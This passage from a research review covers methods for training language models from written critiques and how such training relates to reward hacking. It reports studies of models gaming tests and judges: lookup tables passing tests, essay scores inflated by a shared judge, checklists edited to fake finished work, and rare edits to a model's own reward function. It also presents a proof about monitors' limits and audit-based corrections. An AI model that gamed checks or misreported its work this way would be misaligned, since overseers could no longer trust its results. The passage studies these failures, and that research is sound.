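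The objective is to minimise the sum, over all positions, of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from student to teacher. For two distributions p and q this is Σ p(i) ln[p(i)/q(i)], which is zero when they are equal. The program holds the teacher fixed during the update, because otherwise the teacher could drift towards the student and ignore the feedback. The resulting advantage of a token is

ln(probability with the feedback / probability without it).

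Suppose the agent, while repairing the working-days function, writes a token that opens a special case for one of the tested dates. If the token's probability was 0.40 before a critique that objects to special cases and is 0.05 after it, its advantage is ln(0.05/0.40) = −2.08. A variable name elsewhere in the function is equally probable before and after the critique, so its advantage is 0. GRPO would have given both tokens the same advantage. SDPO also assigns advantages to tokens the agent did not write. If the critique raises the probability of starting a calendar lookup in place of the special case from 0.10 to 0.45, the token that starts the lookup gets an advantage of ln(0.45/0.10) = 1.50. In practice, the program computes advantages for the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

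The example works only if the critique mentions the special case. A test log showing five passes would not mention it, and if the attempt passed, SDPO shows that attempt to the teacher as the correct solution.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with SDPO and with GRPO on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. Part of the gain came from crediting tokens separately. But SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged all the advantages in an attempt into one number, so the content of the feedback mattered too.

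Much of that content was not criticism. The student reached 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with passing attempts alone, and 48.3% with both. On science questions and tool use, SDPO learned only from passing attempts, without written feedback, yet it averaged 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%. These results support self-distillation as a training method more than they support critiques, and a passing attempt carries no more information about correctness than the verifier that accepted it.

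SDPO depends on a model that can use feedback in its prompt. It did worse than GRPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It also needs a teacher that changes more slowly than the student. When the teacher was always the latest copy of the student, training eventually broke down, and accuracy never got above 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with a teacher frozen at the start, and was slightly higher with one that was slowly updated toward the student.

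Unlike GRPO, SDPO can learn before any attempt has passed. Hübotter and colleagues ran it on single problems, including nine that Qwen3-8B almost never solves. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Sampling repeatedly from the untrained model found one in 41.5%, and keeping the feedback in a long conversation found one in 35.6%. The teacher could not solve most of the hard problems either when training began, so it was useful for locating mistakes well before it could write a correct program.

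### Imitating the revision or predicting the critique

Song and colleagues propose two methods under the name reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF). In both, the agent makes an attempt, a critic comments on it, and the agent revises it.

The first method, RLTF-SD (for "self distillation"), trains the agent to produce the revision straight away. The program scores each revision, subtracts a baseline b, and changes the weights in the direction

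(reward of revision − b) × ∇ ln π(revision | task).

Here ∇ is the gradient, and π(revision | task) is the model's probability of producing the revision given only the task, although the critique was also in its context when it wrote the revision.

The choice of baseline affects whether the agent learns from successful revisions. Suppose that one of eight first attempts passes and that, after critiques, all eight revisions pass. GRPO usually uses the mean reward of the revisions as its baseline. That mean is 1, so every advantage is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the eight revisions. This is common when critiques work well. If each revision passes 95% of the time, all eight pass in 66% of groups. Song and colleagues instead use the mean reward of the first attempts, which is 0.125 in this example, so each revision gets an advantage of 0.875.

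They also leave out a standard correction, which weights each revision by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. This ratio is a product over all tokens, so if each of 200 tokens is 2% less likely without the critique, the weight is 0.018. Such weights vary so much that training became unstable. Leaving them out biases the update, but it gave better results.

RLTF-SD still uses the outcome reward to decide which revisions to imitate. A revision that stores the five expected answers would also get 0.875.

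The second method, RLTF-FM (for "feedback modeling"), trains the agent to predict what the critic will write. The objective is to maximise

average reward − λ × [−ln π(critique | task, attempt)],

where λ sets the weight of the prediction. In one step, the program does ordinary reinforcement learning on the rewards and also shows the model a task and an attempt, then makes the critic's actual words more probable. It is less obvious why this should improve the attempts. Song and colleagues argue that when few attempts pass, rewards change the model's internal representations along only a few directions, and predicting critiques changes others. Their proof assumes a fixed set of attempts and a simplified model.

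| Task | GRPO | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (% solved) | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path (% solved) | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 (% solved) | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Story writing (score out of 10) | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

All the figures are for first attempts, with no critic present. The gains are very large on the puzzles and modest in mathematics. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test problems resemble the training problems.

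A model trained with RLTF-FM can also critique its own work. On Knights and Knaves and MATH-500, repeated self-critique improved its answers further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds. In the working-days task, such a model might learn to write the critique "this function stores answers for five pairs of dates", but none of these tasks tests whether it would then stop writing such functions.

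### Learning from first attempts and revisions together

In 2025, Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues proposed Critique-GRPO, which applies GRPO's objective to a group containing both the agent's first attempts and its revisions. According to *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a critic identifies the errors in a failed attempt, the agent revises the attempt, and the revision serves as an example that guides further exploration.

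Suppose all eight attempts at the working-days task fail, and a revision then passes and replaces one of them. The mean reward becomes 0.125. If we don't divide by the standard deviation, the revision gets an advantage of 0.875 and each remaining failure gets −0.125.

Huang and colleagues developed a variant called GOLF. Its revision prompt contains all the failed attempts in the group and their critiques, so the agent can combine partial ideas from several attempts. The agent also practises revising during the same training.

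GOLF gives extra weight to the parts of a revision that the critiques changed. For each token, it divides the agent's probability of writing that token without having read the critiques by the probability after reading them, which gives a ratio u. GRPO normally uses u, but GOLF uses u/(u + 0.1), which makes the pull on a token's log-probability proportional to 0.1u/(u + 0.1)². If a token's probability is 0.05 without the critiques and 0.80 with them, u is 0.0625 and the pull is 0.24. For a token that the critiques did not affect, u is 1 and the pull is 0.08. With the plain ratio, the pulls would have been 0.06 and 1, so the agent would have learned mostly from tokens it was already likely to write.

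Huang and colleagues compared these methods on conversation, instruction following and creative writing. Qwen3-235B supplied scores and critiques during training, and GPT-4o judged the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 39.94 with GRPO on scores alone, 40.92 with Critique-GRPO and 50.19 with GOLF. For Qwen3-8B, the corresponding scores were 66.97, 66.96 and 69.26. In this comparison, critique-guided revisions barely helped until the agent could also see its other failures. Using a different judge for evaluation partly guards against overrating a model that has learned to produce whatever the training judge scores highly, but two language models may well favor the same kinds of answers.

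Adding a successful revision to the group can reduce the reinforcement that a lookup table receives, but by default GOLF adds no revision when the lookup table is the only attempt that passes, which is when one would help most. It adds a revision only if the group's average reward is below 1/N, where N is the number of attempts. If a lookup table passes and the other seven attempts fail, the average is exactly 1/8, so GOLF adds nothing and the lookup table remains the only attempt with a positive advantage.

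### Asking for the attempt that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, turn the critique into part of the instruction. Their feedback-conditional policy learns which attempts tend to attract which feedback. A user then asks for an attempt of the kind that gets good feedback. In symbols,

π(o | x, c) ∝ π_ref(o | x) × p_env(c | x, o),

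where x is the task, o the attempt and c the feedback. The first factor is the probability that the original model makes this attempt, and the second is the probability that the critic responds to it with this feedback. The sign ∝ means that the products still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

In an invented example, the original model repairs the working-days function 10% of the time, writes a lookup table 20% of the time and fails otherwise. A reviewer describes 90% of the repairs, 30% of the lookup tables and 2% of the failures as "correct and general". Multiplying each outcome's frequency by its rate of praise gives 0.09, 0.06 and 0.014. Once these are rescaled to sum to 1, an agent asked for "correct and general" work repairs the function 55% of the time and writes a lookup table 37% of the time. Lookup tables were twice as common as repairs and are now about two thirds as common.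 If the reviewer also praised 90% of the lookup tables, they would remain twice as common as repairs.

Training has two stages. In the first, the original model makes attempts, the critic comments on them, and the model learns to produce each attempt when given its comment followed by the task. Training maximises the average of ln π(o | x, c), where o is the attempt, x is the task and c is the comment. Bad attempts can be used as well as good ones, because a bad attempt is the correct output when the comment describes one. In the second stage, the agent makes new attempts with positive feedback in its prompt, the critic comments on them, and the agent is trained on these attempts with the new comments in place of the positive feedback. If the critic finds a mistake, the attempt therefore becomes an example of that mistake, even though it was generated from a prompt with positive feedback.

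Luo and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, with GPT-5-nano as the critic. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. GRPO, using numerical scores from the same critic, reached 38.4%. The agent had learned what the comments meant, since after the first stage it solved 68.5% of the MATH-500 problems when its prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. The method still used some scores, because the researchers chose one correct and one incorrect attempt per task for the first stage and used the critic's scores to pick out the positive comments.

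They also conclude that the method avoids reward hacking, because GRPO received higher scores from GPT-5-nano late in training while the two methods were about equally accurate. This suggests that the GRPO-trained model learned to raise its scores in ways that did not produce more correct answers. But they did not examine how, and the higher scores could reflect clearer writing as well as exploitation.

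Their own method had a related problem. When the positive comments included praise for conciseness, the agent wrote shorter answers, which earned more praise, and the answers kept shrinking. This made training unstable until the researchers removed comments about length. So critiques can start a feedback loop even when nobody converts them into a number.

### Training on explanations of mistakes

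Some methods for agents assess single actions instead of whole attempts. In an ordinary actor-critic method, the critic outputs a number that predicts how much reward an action will lead to. In Natural Language Actor-Critic, by Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), a language model writes the assessment in words. The agent uses it to improve its action, and training moves the policy towards the improved action. Song and colleagues group this method with others in which a model learns from its own critiques, without outside feedback.

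*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) describes Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which uses a critic that has more information than the agent. The agent first attempts a set of tasks. An expert model with access to a reference solution and the grading criteria then reviews every action. For each wrong action, it writes a critique and a corrected action.

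Suppose a customer-service agent issues a refund without checking who the customer is. The training example keeps this mistake in the record and adds a message asking what was wrong. The agent learns to respond with the expert's explanation, that the policy requires an identity check first, and then the correct action, asking for the booking number. Training minimises the ordinary imitation loss, −ln π(critique and corrected action | record so far), and also includes the agent's correct actions at a tenth of the weight. Once the agent is deployed, nobody interrupts it or asks it to explain itself.

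The tests covered four models on airline and retail customer service and on WebShop, the simulated online shop. CAFT beat training on the corrected actions alone in all eight combinations, by 8.4 percentage points on average. One combination gained 27.3 points, and the other seven averaged 5.6. A separate version trained the agent only on critiques of its mistakes, without the corrected actions. In every combination, it beat a version trained only on the corrections in the same format, by 5.0 points on average. This is good evidence that explanations can improve what an agent does, not just what it can describe.

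Without the expert's extra information, the success rate on the customer-service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points. Shortening the expert's instructions made less difference. Vague critiques can even be harmful. When Luo and colleagues trained their model to reproduce GPT-5-nano's brief, general comments, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%.

Most of these comparisons are with other kinds of imitation. Only one is with score-only training, where Zeng and colleagues ran GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model from three starting points. On new customer-service tasks, the run that started from the CAFT-trained model finished about 5 points above the run from the original model. The third run, which started from a model trained to imitate the expert's complete attempts, earned a higher training reward than the run from the original model but did no better on new tasks.

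### A better teacher can make the student worse

Self-distillation assumes that moving towards a better teacher improves the student. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this can fail for SDPO's objective, even with a perfectly measured update. If η is a small step size, the student's average reward changes by about

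−η × covariance of [reward, ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)],

with the covariance taken over the student's own attempts. Reward therefore rises only if the attempts that the student makes too often, compared with the teacher, tend to be bad ones. The teacher's average reward does not appear in the formula.

Their proof uses a choice between an excellent, a mediocre and a bad action. The probabilities below are invented to fit that pattern, and each step has size 0.1.

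| Action | Reward | Student | Teacher | After an SDPO-type step | After a step straight towards the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 5% | 50% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 75% | 5% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| Bad | 0 | 20% | 45% | 25.5% | 22.5% |
| Average reward | | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.410 | 0.435 |

The teacher earns a higher average reward than the student, but it also chooses the bad action more often. The SDPO-type step mainly suppresses the mediocre action, because the student heavily overuses it. Most of the freed probability goes to the bad action, so the student's average reward falls. With a fixed teacher and enough steps, the student in this example would eventually match the teacher and earn more than it did at the start. In practice, the teacher changes along with the student, so this isn't guaranteed.

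The remedy, DistIL, replaces the KL divergence with the cross-entropy −Σ teacher(y) ln student(y), summed over the possible next tokens y. An idealised small step then moves the student straight towards the teacher, and the average reward rises by η times the teacher's advantage over the student, here 0.1 × 0.100 = 0.010. The proof assumes that the situations the student encounters stay the same during the step and that the model can represent the change. The guarantee applies to any reward on which the teacher outperforms the student, so if feedback makes the teacher pass more tests but do less correct work, the student is guaranteed to improve only at passing tests.

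DistIL also assigns credit over time differently. SDPO compares student and teacher at each token separately. Suppose the agent opens the test file early on and later copies the answers. Opening the file looks harmless, so student and teacher differ only at the copying. SDPO suppresses the copying but doesn't penalize the earlier step for leading to it. Agrawal and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which this leaves the student at an average reward of 1/3, when it could reach 2/5. DistIL adds a term that carries later differences back to the tokens before them.

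DistIL's training step is otherwise much like SDPO's. On LiveCodeBench with Qwen3-8B, DistIL scored 48.2%, SDPO 46.7% and GRPO 40.5%. On science questions, their averages after five hours of training were 76.1%, 73.0% and 71.1% respectively. Correcting SDPO's theoretical flaw therefore added 1.5 points on LiveCodeBench, much less than the 6.2 points SDPO gained over GRPO by using feedback. On the science questions, the correction added 3.1 points and feedback 1.9. DistIL was also steadier. On the biology questions, SDPO's chance of producing at least one correct answer in 16 attempts dropped sharply after about 100 steps.

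### Modest gains for agents

Hübotter and colleagues did not test SDPO on agents that act over many steps, but called this a natural next step. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a version on such agents in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, called hindsight self-distillation. After the agent takes an action and the environment responds, for example with the output of a tool, the teacher scores the same action again with that response in its prompt. The response describes what happened, and the teacher must infer whether the action was a mistake.

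The tasks came from the retail part of τ-bench, a set of customer-service exercises, and a task counted as solved if at least one of four tries succeeded. Qwen3-8B solved 35.7% of tasks before training, 36.8% after SDPO and 39.1% after GRPO. When SDPO's teacher also received the true outcome and the correct information, the student solved only 30.6%, fewer than before training. A smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern. The comparison puts SDPO at some disadvantage, because GRPO learned from rewards and SDPO's main version did not. But the drop with extra information suggests that the teacher's predictions depended on facts the student could not have had when it acted.

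Guo and colleagues found that the teacher itself was weak. In the smaller model, the teacher solved 30.1% of the tasks with the feedback in view, and the student solved 29.4% without it. Their remedy, SELF, trains the agent to predict the environment's response to each action as well as to imitate the teacher. The objective is to minimise

0.2 × prediction loss + 1.0 × self-distillation loss.

The prediction loss is −ln π(response | record so far, action). The program uses each recorded response twice in one step, as a target for the agent to predict and as extra context for the teacher. This raised the smaller model's teacher to 46.7% and its student to 38.7%. The larger model reached 43.2%, about four points above GRPO, without any reward.

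With a lower weight on prediction, the teacher improved further, to 49.1%, but the student fell to 36.5%. The better teacher produced the worse student, as Agrawal and colleagues proved can happen. Training on prediction alone, without self-distillation, reduced the share of tasks the smaller model solved from 27.2% to 20.1%. RLTF-FM and CAFT avoid this problem, perhaps because they also combine feedback prediction with some training on actions.

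### What these papers measured

The table compares each method with training on scores alone. For papers that report many tasks, it gives one or two representative ones. The last column covers only the main results.

| Method | Source of feedback | Tasks | Score-only training → with feedback | Gaming measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDPO | Test errors and the model's own passing attempts | LiveCodeBench | 41.2% → 48.8% | No |
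| RLTF-SD | Critiques from Qwen3-235B | Knights and Knaves; MATH-500 | 37.3% → 80.2%; 52.6% → 54.8% | No |
| RLTF-FM | Critiques from Qwen3-235B | Knights and Knaves; MATH-500 | 37.3% → 88.0%; 52.6% → 56.7% | No |
| Critique-GRPO, in the test by Huang and colleagues | Critiques from Qwen3-235B | Conversation and writing, two models | 39.9 → 40.9; 67.0 → 67.0 | No |
| GOLF | Critiques from Qwen3-235B and other failed attempts | Conversation and writing, two models | 39.9 → 50.2; 67.0 → 69.3 | No |
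| Feedback-conditional policy | Comments from GPT-5-nano | Five mathematics benchmarks | 38.4% → 38.7% | Only indirectly, from the critic's scores |
| CAFT, followed by GRPO | Gemma 4 31B with reference solutions | Airline and retail customer service | About 5 points higher | No |
| DistIL | Test errors and passing attempts | LiveCodeBench | 40.5% → 48.2% | No |
| SDPO on agents, in the test by Guo and colleagues | Responses from the environment | Retail customer service | 39.1% → 36.8% | No |
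| SELF | Responses from the environment | Retail customer service | 39.1% → 43.2% | No |

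## Third view: a critique is only as good as what the critic knows

Sceptics doubt that critiques will do much to prevent gaming. They argue that a critic that sees only what the verifier reports can add nothing about correctness, while one that judges the work independently will sometimes be wrong. An agent trained to satisfy that second critic can learn to exploit its errors, just as it would exploit a weak test.

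The first half of the dilemma rests on a proof and the second on experiments. Neither is as complete as it looks.

### What the training record leaves open

Moya and colleagues' proof concerns what a monitor could work out from the complete record of a training run, which includes every task, every attempt, every verdict from the verifier, and the model's weights, probabilities and gradients throughout. They assumed a complete record so that nobody could blame the result on poor logging.

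Suppose every attempt that passes the five working-days tests is either a real repair or a lookup table. The sensible interpretation is that the repairs are correct and the lookup tables are hacks, but a perverse interpretation could reverse those labels. The verifier accepted both kinds of attempt, so its verdicts are consistent with either interpretation.

Suppose the agent is trained twice from the same weights and with the same random choices, once in a world where the sensible account is true and once in a world where the perverse one is. At the first step, both runs draw the same task and produce the same attempt. The verifier gives both attempts the same reward, because its tests don't depend on which account is true. The program then makes the same update, so both runs begin the second step with identical weights. The same argument applies to every later step, so the two records are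 identical to the end.

No monitor can therefore reliably detect from the record whether any hacking is happening. The same argument applies to comparing a world where every accepted answer is correct with one where some are hacks, so a monitor that raises the alarm in 90% of runs with hacking also raises it in 90% of runs without hacking.

Knowing that hacks exist doesn't help the monitor identify them, because there are hacks under both the sensible and the perverse account. Any label the monitor gives an accepted attempt is right under one account and wrong under the other. Its error probabilities under the two accounts therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

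A method that uses only the record also cannot guarantee that it will make hacks rarer without making correct work rarer. It would have to reduce the lookup tables and spare the repairs under the sensible account, but do the opposite under the perverse one, and no single update can do both.

Training commonly penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. If K is the KL divergence from the reference, the model's probability of hacking stays within √(K/2) of the reference's. For K = 0.02 that is 10 percentage points, which is a useful limit if the reference rarely hacks. The penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't control the direction.

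A critic that sees only "5 of 5 passed" is in the same position as the monitor. If the model passed the tests with a lookup table, the critic's feedback won't identify the problem, so self-distillation can't correct it.

Some critiques used in research contain only a verdict. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested one that reads, in full, "The generated solution is incorrect." Other versions of the critique added the right answer or a model's step-by-step assessment. Only additions like these could give the agent information that the reward did not contain.

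### What a critic that reads the code can rule out

The proof shows that no guarantee can hold for every account compatible with the verifier, including the perverse one. Moya and colleagues write that the proof does not imply that every monitor fails on every task. Someone who knows what a working day is can dismiss the perverse account at once.

In the invented example of 40 accepted attempts, 10 of them lookup tables, each attempt could be correct or a hack. If all 40 are different, there are 2⁴⁰ possible accounts, or about 1.1 trillion. A critic that knows the function must work for any pair of dates can rule out every account in which a lookup table is correct. That leaves 2³⁰ accounts, or about a billion. The lookup tables are hacks in all of them, but the accounts differ on the other 30 attempts, any of which might contain an honest bug.

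The code was already in the record, so the critic adds only the knowledge that connects it to correctness, such as the function's purpose and the rules of the calendar. Many critics have some of this knowledge, so the first half of the dilemma applies to fewer of them than it seems to. It applies to the test log and the bare verdict, but not to a capable model that reads the code and the bug report, at least when the shortcut is crude.

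The value of such a critic depends on how its knowledge differs from the agent's. Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the agent's blind spots, and that a model's own feedback can't supply a fact the model lacks. For example, if a local rule moves Sunday holidays to Monday but the agent believes they are always lost, a second copy of the agent will probably approve the mistake.

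*Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) found that critics sometimes kept to their own mistaken view even after seeing the correct answer. Giving the critiques a fixed structure that began by restating the correct answer noticeably improved them.

### Correcting the training with audits

Moya and colleagues' own remedy is to obtain the missing information through audits, which reveal whether an attempt that the verifier accepted is correct. The training program uses the hacks that audits find to estimate which weight change would make hacking less likely, and adds that change to the ordinary update.

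Reducing hacks can also reduce correct work, because both depend on the same weights. Suppose a model has only two weights. Raising the first by one unit would raise the probability of correct work by 0.4 and of hacks by 0.6. Raising the second by one unit would lower the probability of correct work by 0.3 and raise that of hacks by 0.3. For a given size of update, lowering each weight in proportion to its effect on hacks reduces them the most. Lowering the weights by 0.06 and 0.03 reduces the probability of hacks by 4.5 percentage points and that of correct work by 1.5 points.

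Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. In this example, the first weight affects acceptance and the second does not, so the correction lowers only the second, by 0.03. This smaller correction reduces hacks by 0.9 points and increases correct work by the same amount.

They prove that a strong enough correction of this kind makes hacks rarer and correct work more common. They also bound the hacked share q after training for a time t:

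q(t) ≤ q(0)e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on the hacks, and D is the greatest pressure towards hacking from the verifier's reward. The effect of the initial hacked share fades over time, and the bound approaches D/(4λκ). If D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, this limit is 10%, and doubling λ halves it. The proof assumes that the audits cover every hack the model produces, that their labels are exact, and that the verifier never rejects correct work.

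The language-model experiment used the digit task on which ordinary GRPO left only 2.2% of responses correct. Auditing every accepted response brought the final figure to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of them brought it to 95.2% and reduced the average number of audits per run from 293 to 72. The simpler correction, which keeps the part that affects acceptance, ended about as well, at 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter, but improved more slowly. After five of the 20 rounds, it had reached 65.6% on the prompts used to track progress, compared with 85.0% for the other correction.

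This small number of audits was probably enough because nearly all the hacks were alike. The model had learned to copy a misleading hint, and each copy the auditor caught revealed the same fault. Moya and colleagues also tested a fixed set of audits on a small neural network trained on an artificial problem. When the set covered only a small part of the hacks, the network still hacked often at the end of training. An agent with many different tricks would presumably need more audits than these figures suggest.

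An audit here is a single yes or no, with no explanation. The correction therefore worked by adding knowledge of the right answers, without using language, which supports the sceptics' central claim. But the auditor was a program that had every right answer, whereas human reviewers and language models make mistakes. If an auditor regularly approves one kind of hack, training can still reinforce it.

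### Who scores the critic?

Training a critic to judge for itself requires a way to score its critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies models that compare two responses, critique each and then choose the better one. Developers use these models to supply rewards for other models, but usually train them only on whether they chose correctly, so the critiques go unchecked.

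A model choosing between two answers can often pick the right one for a bad reason. In one example, a model compared two explanations of the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually accurate and preferred the first for its structure. A human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. According to Wang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct choices, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 34%, and a smaller specialised model with 44%. In mathematics, by contrast, right answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

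In the same paper, Wang and colleagues tested how much the critic's information matters. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, and asked models to do the same. GPT-5 mini judged 24 correctly on its own, and 42 when it could compare each critique's main points with ones that a human had written. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 36 to 45 with the same help.

They therefore trained the model with a reward for matching human critiques, and it gamed the reward twice. They first measured the match by recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critique also made. If a human makes two points, a 20-point critique that includes both has perfect recall, so the model learned to write many points. Its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks got worse.

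They switched to the F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the model's points that match the human's). The 20-point critique has a precision of only 0.10, so its F1 is 0.18. This worked for a while, but late in a longer run the model began to repeat the same critique over and over. Its output became extremely long, and its choices between responses got worse even as the reward for its critiques climbed.

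Wang and colleagues don't explain why repetition was rewarded, but the reason may be how F1 is calculated. A critique received the reward if its F1 score was above 0.5. Suppose it makes one of the human's two points and one mistaken point. Its precision and recall are both 0.5, so its F1 score is exactly 0.5 and it gets no reward. If it makes the good point nine times, and the scorer counts each repeat as a match, its precision rises to 0.9 and its F1 score to 0.64. To fix this, the researchers told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

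Human critiques still improved the results. With the repaired reward, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% over seven test sets, compared with 61.6% when trained only on its choices. A chatbot trained with the repaired-reward model's judgements won 52% of comparisons against one trained with the choice-only model's judgements, and lost 39%. So a critique-based reward can be open to gaming and still be better than the reward it replaces. Later, *EnGRICH* (2026) tightened the check further by turning human critiques into lists of key points and testing whether a model's critique covers each one correctly.

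Critics can also game other scoring methods. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to grade mathematical proofs and found that it could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The developers trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports reward hacking by a critic trained on unequal numbers of right and wrong solutions. If 80% of the solutions are right, for example, a critic earns 80% of the reward by approving everything. Balancing right and wrong solutions one to one solved the problem.

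*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) compared several critics. Those trained on a model's preferences between critiques were thorough, but their suggestions were often vague and they sometimes criticised the wrong thing. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards a critic for accurate verdicts and for revisions that succeed, so its training still depends on the outcome check. Where no such check exists, as in creative writing, another model usually makes the final judgement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tried three rewards for critics, all supplied by a model judge.

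A stronger judge makes fewer errors, but they may be the same kinds of errors. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined cases in which a judge credited a response with meeting a criterion and three other judges disagreed. In 36% of these cases, the response met only part of the criterion. In 35%, the judge treated something implied as if it had been stated, and in 29% it matched the response to the criterion too loosely. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly identical. An agent that learns to satisfy only part of a criterion might therefore get credit from both judges, though less often from the stronger one.

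Like ECHO's frozen critic, a model that scores critiques can become outdated as the model in training changes. Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the critique reward so that they would need fewer human critiques. Its accuracy declined steadily during training when they left it fixed, but stayed high when they kept updating it on new critiques paired with human critiques for comparison.

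*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) measured the same decay in a system where a learned model predicts how well an agent's proposals will work. The researchers ran the proposals to see which were better than average. Of the proposals reinforced under a fixed predictor, 18% were worse than average at step 16, 46% by step 64, and 55% by step 128. With a regularly refreshed predictor, the figure stayed between 30% and 36%. The refreshed predictor did not start out better, but it kept learning from new results.

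### Gaming without any training

Agents can also exploit a critic within a single conversation, while their weights stay the same. The first evidence came from older models. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 as both judge and author. The judge scored a college application essay and suggested improvements, the author revised it, and the cycle was repeated five times. The researchers tested 23 essays under four conditions and hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to score every version.

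The judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A separate copy of GPT-3.5 that saw one essay at a time gave scores close to the humans', so the inflation came from the shared history and not simply from using a model as judge. When author and judge saw different amounts of that history, the gap was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 showed a milder form of the problem, and human scores for its later essays rose.

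Pan and colleagues think the author and judge made the same misjudgements because they were the same model. They also describe a parallel study, led by a different Pan, in which a model that kept revising tweets to get more engagement made them more toxic.

A critique can lead to gaming even if it contains no mistakes. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) showed models their score after each attempt and, if it was low, asked them to reflect on how to do better. In one task, a checklist recorded research work that the model had not finished, and the model could earn a high score only by editing the checklist to make the work look complete. GPT-4o mini never did this in 10,000 separate attempts. When it could reflect and retry, it edited the checklist in 2% of runs, and a stronger model did so in 97%.

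The reflections contained no information about correctness beyond the score, so if the sceptics are right, they should not have reduced gaming. They made it worse by helping the models search for whatever would raise the score. In one abridged transcript, a model already fine-tuned on two easier gaming tasks first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete. After one reflection, it said that everything was done. However, the tasks offered no honest way to get a high score, so the gaming rates are weak evidence of what these models would do if they had one.

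McKee-Reid and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on successful attempts from such runs, then tested it without reflection. In two of three repetitions, the model very occasionally edited the function that calculated its own reward. It never did so after training on successful single attempts. The experiments were small and the edits rare, so this is only weak evidence that shortcuts found by reflection carry over into the weights.

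More recent work finds the same problem in saved prompts, which methods such as Feedback Descent improve through written feedback. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic revision to a prompt raised a judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. In a separate incident, corrupted labels caused the process to delete correct compliance rules.

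A bad critique in one conversation may spoil one answer, while a bad line in a saved prompt affects every later task. But people can read a prompt and restore an old version, which is much harder with weights. Wahi compares gaming through weights, through prompts and through choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, and concludes that none is always the most vulnerable. For example, if a judge gives everything one point too many, no method can exploit the error, because the ranking is still right. A small change to a prompt is dangerous if it leads directly to something the judge overrates. The paper presents a theoretical framework with published examples, but no new experiments on language models.

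### Following a wrong critique

An agent may exploit a weak critic, but it may also simply believe one. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models multiple-choice questions in five languages along with a claim about what someone else had answered. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without such a claim. The models switched to a wrong answer 41.1% of the time when the prompt attributed it to an expert, and 12.5% of the time when the prompt attributed the same answer to a majority. Ravikiran and Vohra note that some deference may be rational, since experts usually know more. But the models accepted the same wrong answer much more often when it was labeled as an expert's, and a confident critique might carry similar weight.

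*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested how models respond when told, without explanation, that their answers to chemistry questions are wrong, whether or not they are. Depending on the stage of training, the models abandoned 22% to 32% of their right answers and corrected only about 6% of their wrong ones. They seemed to treat the message as an order to change the answer rather than as evidence about whether it was right.

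In the first stage, rejection turned 31.0% of right answers wrong and corrected 6.3% of wrong ones. If the same rates apply when a critic chooses which answers to reject, more than 31.0/(31.0 + 6.3), or 83%, of the answers it rejects must be wrong for its rejections to do more good than harm. A critique that gives reasons should do better than a bare "wrong", but by this calculation a fairly good critic can still make an agent worse.

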